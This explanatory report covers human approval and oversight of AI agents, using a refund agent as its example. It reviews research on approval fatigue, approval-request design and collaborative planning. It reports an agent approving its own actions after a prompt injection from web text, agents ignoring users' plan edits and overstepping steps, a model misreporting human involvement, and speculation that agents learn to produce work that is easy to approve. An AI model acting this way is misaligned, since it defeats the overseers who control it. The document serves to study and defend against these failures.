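If the runtime loses the saved state, the clerk's approval of the refund has no effect, or the agent starts the case again and sends a second request. This often happens because the developer kept something only in memory. Cloudflare's *Rules of Workflows* describes a list that a workflow fills before a three-hour sleep and that is empty when the workflow resumes. In LangGraph, each saved run has an ID, and resuming with the wrong one starts a new run with no history. According to AWS, AgentCore shuts down an idle machine after 15 minutes by default and replaces every machine within eight hours, so an overnight approval shouldn't rely on that machine's memory.

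Updating the agent while a run is paused can also cause problems, because the new software may not be able to use the old state. OpenAI recommends saving a version number with each paused run and keeping the old version installed to finish it.

Duplicate execution is easier to spot, because the customer gets two refunds or two emails. It can easily happen in LangGraph, because a resumed run restarts the whole step that contained the pause, including any code before the pause. If that code sends the customer a "we are reviewing your request" message, the customer receives it twice. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat.

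A payment can also go through just as the connection fails, so the software treats the payment as failed and tries again. Cloudflare advises checking whether the charge has already gone through before attempting it. This helps, but two attempts running at the same time could both check before either one pays. The idempotency key prevents a double charge in that case.

A stale approval is harder to notice. Suppose the request goes out on Monday, a colleague sends the customer a replacement grinder on Wednesday, and the clerk approves the refund on Thursday. The approval record shows no error, because the right person approved the right call and the payment went out once. Someone would have to compare the record with the order history to find the mistake. LangChain recommends re-reading outside information, such as prices, stock and policies, after a long pause and before acting. An expiry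 time also limits how out of date an approval can be.

If nobody answers, requests pile up and customers write in again to ask where their money is. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after 4 hours, passes the request to a manager after 24, and gives up after 7 days. The bottleneck is the reviewers rather than the software. According to Cloudflare's *Limits*, millions of workflows can wait at once without counting towards an account's limit on running jobs. But if the retailer's agent works through a two-day weekend and its reviewers don't, 400 flagged refunds will be waiting on Monday, which is 20 hours of work.

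The retailer also has to decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer in time. AWS says the safe choice is usually to block the action. If the retailer automatically approved a day's 200 flagged refunds, it would pay out $4,200 for the 28 that were errors. Blocking them would delay the 172 correct refunds, which would annoy customers but be easier to fix. Automatic approval would also move the reviewer from in the loop to on the loop, perhaps without anyone deciding that this was acceptable.

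Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) separates "decline", where the person says no, from "cancel", where they dismiss the question without choosing, for example by closing the window. After a cancellation, the server can ask again later. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, recommends a clean refusal when the client can't put the question to anyone, so that a destructive action neither hangs nor runs without confirmation.

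Finally, the action that runs may differ from the one the clerk saw. The summary on the screen may not match the call, the call may change after the clerk reads it, or one approval may cover several actions. In OpenAI's toolkit, for example, an approver can approve every later call to the same tool in that run. A clerk who did this for the $45 refund would also approve a later $450 refund without seeing it.

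This fault may go unnoticed until someone compares the approval with the payment, because the payment has a valid approval attached. It is the main reason to tie each approval to the exact action. The runtime should build the clerk's screen from the saved call, run only that call, and stop if the fingerprints differ.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a similar safeguard. While waiting for an answer, a server can leave its saved state with the client, which returns it with the answer. MCP's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers to treat the returned state as if an attacker controlled it. If the state affects what the server may do, the server must be able to detect tampering. The state should also include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. Someone could still use the same valid state twice before it expires, so if an action must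 happen only once, the server has to enforce that itself.

Approvals that cover future actions can save a lot of clicking, but AWS advises making each one revocable and limiting it to a specific command, set of details or resource. It says approving all future operations of one type effectively removes human oversight from them.

### What the log must record

AWS recommends recording who reviewed each request, when the system notified them, when they responded, what the operation was, what they decided and whether anyone escalated it. This shows who approved a refund, but an auditor also needs to know whether the approved refund was the one that went out. The retailer should therefore add:

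- the rule that sent the refund to a person
- the exact call and information that the clerk saw, with the fingerprint
- any edit, with the values before and after it
- the reason for the decision, if the clerk gave one
- the call that ran, when it ran, and the payment service's reference number
- the versions of the agent, its instructions and the approval rules
- requests that expired, and answers that the runtime refused as late, duplicate or unauthorised

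Recording when the clerk opened the request is also useful, because the time between notification and response includes the hours the request waited in the queue and is therefore a poor measure of how long the clerk spent reading.

These records need separate storage that the agent shouldn't be able to edit. Cloudflare keeps the state of a finished workflow for 3 days on its free plan. On its paid plan, it keeps the state for 7 days by default and 30 at most. If a customer disputed a refund two months later, the workflow system would already have deleted the case.

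## Designing approval requests that people will read

A retailer's software can hold a refund until a clerk approves it, but this helps only if the clerk notices when the amount is wrong. People often miss such errors, probably partly because of how the request is designed.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people judge these requests. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was looking for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed,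 so nothing dangerous could run.

The testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). A permission classifier, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a human approver, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers would have added very little to the classifier, since they stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through.

People also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, as one would expect from approval fatigue. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. For the retailer, reviewing the 200 flagged refunds would gain $314 a day at a catch rate of 17% but lose $190 a day at 5%.

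There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to refunds. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have clicked through more readily than they would at work. They also probably knew less about what a command could damage. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

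The fall over a session is also hard to interpret, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who approve everything quickly. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a smaller university study, gave people more time and more to inspect. Its 36 participants completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not detect, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such errors (39%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed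 the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A clerk who spends three minutes on a refund should do better than someone who glances at a command, so 13.6% is probably too low for the retailer. But neither study gives much support for the assumed 60%, and the clerks' confidence would be a poor guide to the true figure.

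### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people review requests. If 40 of the retailer's 1,000 refunds are incorrect, a perfect clerk would approve 96% of them. A clerk who caught 60% of the errors and never stopped a correct refund would approve 97.6%, and one who never looked would approve 100%. The comparison with plans is more informative because it shows that users of the same product are willing to say no.

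One explanation is that people can judge a plan much more easily than a command. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, which users can compare with what they wanted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. A user could read the prompt carefully and still not know what they were approving.

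A survey of 203 developers who use coding agents fits this explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 65% stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% did so when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to approve actions without close review. Among them, 61% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that code is easier to check because it stays on the screen and developers can return to it. To approve an action, the developer has to predict the effects of something that hasn't happened yet, often in the middle of other work.

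But the gap may have other explanations. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, or depend more on taste. Rejecting a plan may also be an easy and normal way to refine it. And a user may see one plan and then dozens of prompts, and so read the plan before tiring of reviews. To separate these explanations, someone would have to present the same decision to similar people as a plan and as a command.

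It seems sensible for the retailer to ask clerks about things they know, such as whether $45 is a fair refund for a cracked grinder, and to keep technical details of the tool call out of the way. But approving a plan can't replace approving the payment, because the agent learns about the set only later. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews with 17 experienced developers, from Dhanorkar and Passi's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), as evidence that developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

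### How attention fails

Fatigue can't fully explain why people accept bad suggestions, since the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

One reason is automation bias. Suppose the customer paid $90 for a set containing a grinder and a kettle, and the agent prices the grinder at $45 by splitting the total in half. The grinder normally costs more than the kettle, so a clerk working alone might have given it a larger share, but may accept $45 because the system produced it.

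Anchoring has a similar effect but depends on what people see first. Once the clerk has seen $45, their estimate starts from that number, and $48 may feel like a generous correction. If they had worked out an amount before seeing the agent's figure, that figure could not have influenced their estimate.

Loss of situation awareness means losing track of what is going on around a decision. A clerk who handled refunds by hand would notice that many grinders had arrived cracked this week and might call the warehouse. A clerk who sees only the agent's finished requests may not notice the pattern. Reading each request more carefully won't help much, because the missing information isn't in it.

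These problems get worse as the agent gets better, which is Bainbridge's irony of automation. The clerk then has fewer errors to practise on, and those that remain are likely to be the difficult ones.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a possible small-scale version of this. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came straight after one where the checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are very small, the tasks differed in difficulty, and overall participants caught about the same share of hidden errors before a visible failure as after one (39% and 40%). Still, the result suggests that the alertness people gain from seeing a failure can disappear very quickly.

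If so, that is another reason to review only the flagged refunds. One in seven of those is wrong, compared with one in 25 of all refunds, so the clerk encounters errors much more often.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the work wears down the attention, judgement and skill it requires. Some steps of their argument are much better supported than others.

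| Step in the argument | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce more than an overseer can follow, so people start approving without reading | Developers' own accounts; the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment | Fairly strong |
| Overloaded people rely on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent text or passed tests | Many experiments on AI advice, but fewer on agents | Strong for advice, moderate for agents |
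| Long use of AI weakens critical thinking and professional skill | Observational studies, self-reports and brain recordings of people writing essays | Suggestive |
| Overseeing agents causes this lasting loss | Mostly inferred from other kinds of automation | Weak |
| Developers train agents on tired approvals, and the agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve | Inferred from related problems in chatbots | Speculative |

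The important question is whether the damage lasts. A break will help clerks who are only tired, but not clerks who can no longer price a half-set because they have spent months approving refunds. Mitchell and colleagues make a plausible case for lasting damage, but they cite no study that followed people overseeing agents for months and measured their catch rate.

Two results from Dissanayake and colleagues point slightly the other way. Participants with more experience of AI agents did no worse at catching errors than those with less. Participants also caught 51% of hidden errors in the second round, up from 28% in the first, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. A single session with 36 people can't establish what happens over months of work, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with the software. But the results raise the possibility that people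 get worse at catching errors mainly when nobody tells them what they missed.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search user only judges a result, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Their argument seems only partly convincing. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, so some may be shifting their attention from approval prompts to more useful monitoring.

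But knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show what caused it, but a retailer can't count on a training session on automation bias to fix the problem.

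### Better displays help less than expected

Better explanations and logs may not be enough for people to oversee agents well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested this with an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In one experiment, 12 people used three different displays to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The questions differed between displays, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

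The researchers then built a display around requirements and assumptions and compared it with the agent's ordinary log, using 12 new participants. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the log, too small a difference to mean much. With the new display, people who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds instead of 271, but people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

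The green ticks beside requirements may have contributed to this false confidence. A tick appeared whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, even if the agent was wrong. A "Policy check passed" line in a refund request would have the same weakness if the agent wrote it.

Reducing the number of bad actions that reach a person may help more than improving how approval requests are displayed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The oversight method had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them.

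### What a request should show

A clerk needs to know at least what the action will affect, the current state of whatever it affects, exactly what will change, and why. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer permission requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. The researchers recommend showing users clearly whether they can reverse an action.

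This advice is sensible, but there is little direct evidence that it helps reviewers catch more errors. Wu and colleagues also recommend previewing an action's effects, but they leave the claim that previews improve decisions as a hypothesis for others to test.

One experiment suggests that describing an action plainly won't be enough. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, during which the agent sometimes went beyond what the user had requested. The prompts described each action without recommending approval. According to Salerno and colleagues, people still explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the request. Letting people write rules in advance blocked fewer of these actions than asking about each one.

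### Fewer requests, in batches

People who get too many approval requests eventually find a way to stop them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that users had approved actions automatically in 80 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 31, the prompt had not included enough information for them to decide.

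Sending more cases to a person can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that the safest policy sends only some of the risky actions for review. The result comes from a model with no human subjects, so the retailer can't use it to determine how many requests are too many.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the whole batch as a "diff", a side-by-side view of the old and new versions with the changes marked. The retailer could list 20 refunds for broken mugs in one table, with the price paid, the refund due under the policy and the refund proposed. A $120 refund on a $12 mug would stand out in the table, but a reviewer might miss it in 20 separate messages.

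Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs of the agent's code were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. This is only indirect evidence that diffs improve approvals, because these developers may just be more careful people and the diffs showed code rather than actions.

Batches also carry a risk, because a clerk with an "approve all" button can approve 20 refunds as carelessly as one. The retailer should let the clerk remove or change individual refunds, and keep unusual ones such as half-sets out of the batch.

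Mitchell and colleagues also suggest remedies that don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue, including compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts and regular work without the agent. The retailer could divide the 200 flagged cases among four clerks so that nobody handles more than 50 a day, which would take each clerk two and a half hours at three minutes a case. The limit of 50 comes from an experiment with much quicker decisions, so it is only a starting point.

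### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a machine's suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's, which prevents anchoring and leaves data for later analysis. They also suggest letting reviewers choose when to see the agent's answer, or asking them what assumption an approval depends on. A blunter option is to keep the "approve" button inactive for a few seconds.

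Much of the support for cognitive forcing comes from a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos on AI-assisted decisions. The technique reduced overreliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations, but people tended to dislike the designs that worked best, finding them frustrating or complex.

The evidence is less clear for longer work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". The assumption group accepted flawed work least often, clearly less often than the group asked about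 a failed step but not clearly less often than the control group.

A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this. In it, the assumption group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. Tasks with planted errors also appear easier than those without, the opposite of the raw results, so the analysis may have swapped accurate and inaccurate answers. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence that asking about assumptions works better than asking nothing.

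People's preferences were also inconclusive. Participants rated the combined questions as more helpful than either question alone, but the combination did not clearly improve their accuracy. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions question, but one called it "more annoying than helpful". Another said the question about a failed step interrupted their thinking.

The retailer can at least work out how much friction would have to raise the catch rate to cover its cost. A 30-second delay on each of the 200 flagged refunds would take 100 minutes a day and cost about $67, so it would need to raise the catch rate by 1.6 percentage points. Asking clerks to enter their own amount first might add a minute to each case, which would cost $133 a day and require a 3.2-point increase. Both increases seem achievable, but it would make sense to start with the half-sets, where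 a second opinion on the amount is most valuable. Even if the clerk and the agent choose the same amount, they could both have misread the same policy.

### One refund request, rewritten

A developer in a hurry might send the clerk this:

```
Allow tool call?
refund_payment(order="20817", amount_cents=4500, method="original")
[Approve]   [Reject]
```

It is accurate, and the clerk could approve it in a second. But it doesn't mention that the grinder was part of a set, and the clerk would have to open the order to find out. A better request would look like this:

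| | Refund $45.00 for a cracked coffee grinder? |
|---|---|
| Target | Order 20817; the card used for the purchase |
| Current state | Customer paid $90 for a grinder and kettle set. No refund or replacement so far |
| Exact change | Total refunded on this order goes from $0 to $45 |
| Reason | The customer reports that the grinder arrived cracked. The policy allows refunds for damaged items |
| Agent's assumption | The policy has no rule for half a set, so the agent split the price equally. Sold separately, the grinder costs $75 and the kettle $45, which would make the grinder's share $56.25 |
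| If this is wrong | The retailer can pay more later, but would have to ask the customer to return an overpayment |
| Choices | Refund $45; change the amount; ask a question; refuse this refund; stop splitting sets equally |

The assumption is the most important line because it shows the clerk where their judgement could change the result. Software should fill in the target, current state and exact change from the order system and the saved tool call. The agent can write the reason and the assumption, but the screen should label them as the agent's account.

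The request offers more choices than "approve" and "reject" because participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* wanted to be able to suggest an alternative. The last two choices are separate because refusing one action is different from ruling out a whole approach, as Salerno and colleagues point out. A clerk may want to refuse this refund because the customer has already received a replacement, without changing how the agent prices other sets.

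The new version shows $45 in the title, so it anchors the clerk to that amount more strongly than the original did. To avoid this for half-sets, the retailer could first show the order, the item prices and the customer's complaint, and reveal the agent's amount only after the clerk has entered their own.

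## Working with the agent while it runs

By the time an approval request reaches the clerk, the agent has made most of its choices. In the grinder case, it had already assumed that half the set was worth half the price, and the clerk could only correct the result. People can affect the work earlier by answering the agent's questions, interrupting it, or working with it on a shared plan or screen.

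### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a customer who bought two grinders this year writes that "the grinder" arrived cracked. The agent is 80% sure which order they mean, and refunding the wrong one would cost the retailer $150. Asking the customer costs $5, counting the delay and the chance of annoying them.

Guessing would cost 20% × $150, or $30, on average, so the agent should ask. If it were 98% sure, guessing would cost $3 on average, so it should go ahead without asking. Asking and guessing cost the same when the agent is 96.7% sure.

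This is the value-of-information rule. An answer is worth the expected cost of acting now minus the expected cost of acting with the answer. Let *p* be the chance of error without asking, *p′* the chance of error after the answer, *L* the loss and *q* the cost of the question. The agent should ask when

(*p* − *p′*) × *L* > *q*.

The example assumes that the customer always answers correctly, so *p′* is zero. If customers named the wrong order one time in ten, an agent that is 80% sure would still save $10 by asking, after the $5 cost of the question. An agent that is 90% sure would gain nothing from the answer, because it would be no more reliable than the agent's own guess. An answer also has no value if it can't change what the agent does. If the same $45 would go to the same card for either order, the agent has little reason to ask.

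The agent could instead send the case to a clerk. A clerk's review costs $2 and catches 60% of errors, making it the cheapest option when the chance of error is between 2.2% and 5%. Above 5%, asking the customer, who knows which grinder broke, is better.

As with the risk score, the rule works only if the agent's probabilities are accurate. An agent that is 98% sure but right only 80% of the time would skip the question and lose an average of $25 each time.

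### Do agents ask at the right time?

Training an agent to ask questions at the right moment is hard because developers rarely know when that is. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, contrast this with learning to defer, where past cases show when handing over to a person would have helped. Their system, Magentic-UI, is a Microsoft prototype that lets a person and an agent share a web browser. In a short written description, the researchers instruct the coordinating model that it can ask the user to clarify the task, but should try everything else before asking for help. They settled on this policy by using the system informally.

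Twelve people then tried it. Five wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague, such as a question about budget before the agent recommended restaurants. Six thought the agent didn't need approval to put an item in a shopping cart. The prototype seems to have asked for input at the wrong times, so changing only how often it asked would not have fixed the problem. Two participants preferred to get several questions at once.

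Agents also fail to ask for help when they are stuck. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 sessions in which people worked with an agent and found communication failures in 65% of them. In one session, the agent kept hitting the same error while running code, but did not ask for help or use the person's suggestion.

Some researchers have trained agents to decide when to bring in a person. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, ReHAC, that used reinforcement learning to do this. A small amount of well-timed help improved its results, but only on fairly short tasks with fixed goals.

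Claude asks questions more often on complex tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To check whether a question was necessary, someone would have to let the agent continue without an answer and see whether it went wrong.

### Who stops the agent, and why

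Anthropic also looked at why Claude Code stops and why its users interrupt it. The researchers sampled 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, where a turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it stops. Claude read the transcripts and grouped the reasons, and the researchers merged and renamed some of the groups. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
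|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
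| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Under the value-of-information rule, asking for a missing password is usually worthwhile because the agent can't continue without it. Offering a choice between approaches, the most common reason agents stopped, is worthwhile only if the user's preference matters.

As users gain experience, they more often let Claude run without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes from the two trends together that experienced users still oversee Claude through "some form of active monitoring".

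### Does this show active monitoring?

Active monitoring is a plausible explanation for the increase in interruptions, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. People who approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, while those who approve everything automatically have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Some of the increase may therefore be objections that would otherwise have been refusals.

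Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. If corrections and missing context account for 32% of experienced users' interruptions too, they occur in only about 3% of those users' turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same trend more sceptically, saying experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

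Anthropic studied a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. Anthropic suggests, plausibly, that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer.

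People who watch an agent work don't always step in when they notice a problem. One participant in the study by Mozannar and colleagues saw the agent looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial site and said that this defeated the point, but decided to trust the result anyway.

The study is also limited to one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and its Claude Code data is almost all programming, where people can test the output before using it. The retailer can't test a refund that way. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, which pushed new users towards overseeing it by approving each action. A permission classifier is now the default, so the same comparison might give quite different results.

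How often people interrupt an agent doesn't show what share of its mistakes they catch. Inside Anthropic, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop could mean that Claude made fewer mistakes or that people missed more of them. To tell the difference, Anthropic would need to count the mistakes that users let through.

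A user's knowledge may matter more than how often they step in. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those with novices. Expertise meant knowledge of the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert on an accounting script. However, Claude rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so some users may have been rated more expert because their sessions went well.

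### When the user changes the task

An interruption helps only if the agent revises its work correctly. Suppose the customer writes halfway through the case that the kettle broke, not the grinder. The agent has to name the kettle in its email, and also discard the price it worked out for the grinder and calculate a new one.

In April 2026, Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, InterruptBench, to test this. It uses 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. A language model rewrote each task as an initial request and a later message that added a detail, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition, and the researchers checked the rewrites. The later message normally arrived after the agent had taken 60% as many actions as it took when given only the initial request.

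When the message added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 44%, and the three open-weight models completed between 23% and 30%. Most of the successes came within the first ten actions. Using the message mattered most when it was a correction, because most models almost never succeeded without it.

In one failed run, the user asked whether walking or driving to a university was quicker, then added a new starting point. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old address in the map's "From" box, so it compared the wrong journeys. A refund agent could fail in the same way by apologising for the broken kettle but refunding the grinder. After any change to the request, it would be sensible for the retailer's software to make the agent look up the item again and recalculate the refund.

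When the missing information was split across three messages, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 42% of tasks, up from 21% after the first message alone. Each message contained something the agent needed, so the improvement doesn't mean that interrupting an agent more often helps in itself. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell from 21.2% after two messages to 20.6% after three, perhaps because it failed to combine the last message with the earlier ones.

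The scores are hard to interpret. The main comparison is with runs that never received the later message, so a low score may reflect a hard website as much as trouble changing course. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. No real users took part, and they might interrupt at a worse moment or explain themselves less clearly.

### Sharing a plan and a screen

In co-planning, the agent drafts a plan and the person edits it before work starts. Magentic-UI first asks about anything unclear, then shows its plan as a list of steps in plain language. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, the agent plans to search Amazon for a laptop charger, but the user knows that only the manufacturer sells the official one and changes that step.

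This fits how people already divide work with coding agents. In its June 2026 study, Anthropic estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users are also much more willing to reject a plan than a command.

But the agent does not always follow the agreed plan. Magentic-UI often did more than a step described, and three of the 12 participants said it had ignored their changes to the plan.

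Step-by-step editing lets people revise an agent's plan as results come in. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor for researchers in which each step of a plan is assigned to either the agent or the user. The agent can run the whole plan or stop after each step, but it always waits at the user's steps. If the agent finds ten papers and two are irrelevant, the researcher can delete those two before the next step uses them. When someone makes a major change to a step, the software rewrites the later steps to match.

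In a takeover, the person does part of the work directly. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a browser extension that lets the user pause the agent, click or type on the page themselves, and then press "resume". While the agent runs, the extension highlights and explains its next click, and the agent goes ahead unless the user objects within five seconds. This puts the user on the loop. Five seconds may be enough to notice a click on the wrong menu, but not to check the price of half a set.

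Handing control back to the agent is easy to get wrong because the agent has to know what the person did. Suppose a clerk changes the refund from $45 to $56.25 on the payment page and then lets the agent continue. If the agent works from its saved state and doesn't look at the page again, it may tell the customer to expect $45. CowPilot records the user's clicks and typing while the agent is paused. A language model removes irrelevant actions and converts the rest to the format used for the agent's own actions, and the agent receives this history when it resumes. Magentic-UI instead asks users to tell the agent about any changes, which they could easily forget.

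Collaborative Gym lets the person and the agent edit a shared document or send messages at any time, without taking turns. The software notifies both of them when the shared material changes. Each can also keep some material private, such as search results.

Sharing a screen also creates a security problem, because the agent may be able to reach the controls meant for the person. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 24 attacks, and none succeeded with its normal protections on. With the protections off, hostile text on a web page led the agent to log into its own interface and approve its own actions. A retailer should make sure its agent can't log in as a clerk.

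### Results with real people

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huq and colleagues: CowPilot | Three of the researchers, on 27 web tasks | Agent alone and person alone | Success on 95% of tasks together, 48% for the agent alone and 89% for people alone |
| Shao and colleagues: Collaborative Gym | 99 people in 150 sessions | Agent alone | Joint work preferred for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of literature reviews |
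| Feng and colleagues: Cocoa | 16 researchers | A chat assistant using the same model | Easier to steer (median rating 4 out of 5, against 3), with no clear difference in ease of use or usefulness |
| Mozannar and colleagues: Magentic-UI | 12 people for an hour each | Nothing | Usability score of 75 out of 100; five wanted to use it often |

The CowPilot result is the most striking, but also one of the least reliable. The gap between 95% success with the agent and 89% without it is less than two tasks per person, and the participants were building the system themselves. They took 1.1 steps per task with the agent's help, compared with 9.9 without it, but this doesn't count the time they spent watching the agent's other 6.4 steps. With a much weaker model, people and the agent together succeeded on 81% of tasks, less than people achieved alone.

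Shao and colleagues tested far more people but did not compare joint work with people working alone. The agent working alone also saw only the original request, while the agent working with a person learned what that person wanted along the way. The results therefore show that people can improve an agent's work, but not whether the agent improved what people would have done alone. In a smaller test, professional travel planners and data analysts preferred working freely to taking turns 70% of the time.

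Cocoa changed how people spent their time more than how useful they found the results. Participants spent 34% of the session reading the agent's output with Cocoa, compared with 54% with the chat assistant. They also spent much more time correcting the output when they used Cocoa. In the lab, most gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own research, they kept more steps for themselves, especially close reading and developing the main idea. An hour in a lab may therefore be a poor guide to how people will share work with an agent once they are used to it.

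Most of these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A stronger agent would make fewer mistakes, so the gains from fixing them would probably shrink. But participants also stepped in to express a preference or keep control of personal information, and they would still have those reasons with a better model.

For the retailer, shared work is probably too slow for ordinary refunds. A 15-minute session with a clerk would cost $10. A normal review of a flagged refund costs $2 and leaves a 5.6% chance of error, which brings the expected cost to $10.40. Even if the shared session prevented every error, it would save only 40 cents. A shared session makes more sense for a disputed bulk order, where an error could cost thousands of dollars.

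### Results with simulated users

Researchers also test these systems with a language model simulating the user. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but the results depend on what information the simulated user has and how readily it helps.

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions that needed web searches, files or calculations. It answered 30.3% correctly alone, 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model but had no extra information, and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each question.

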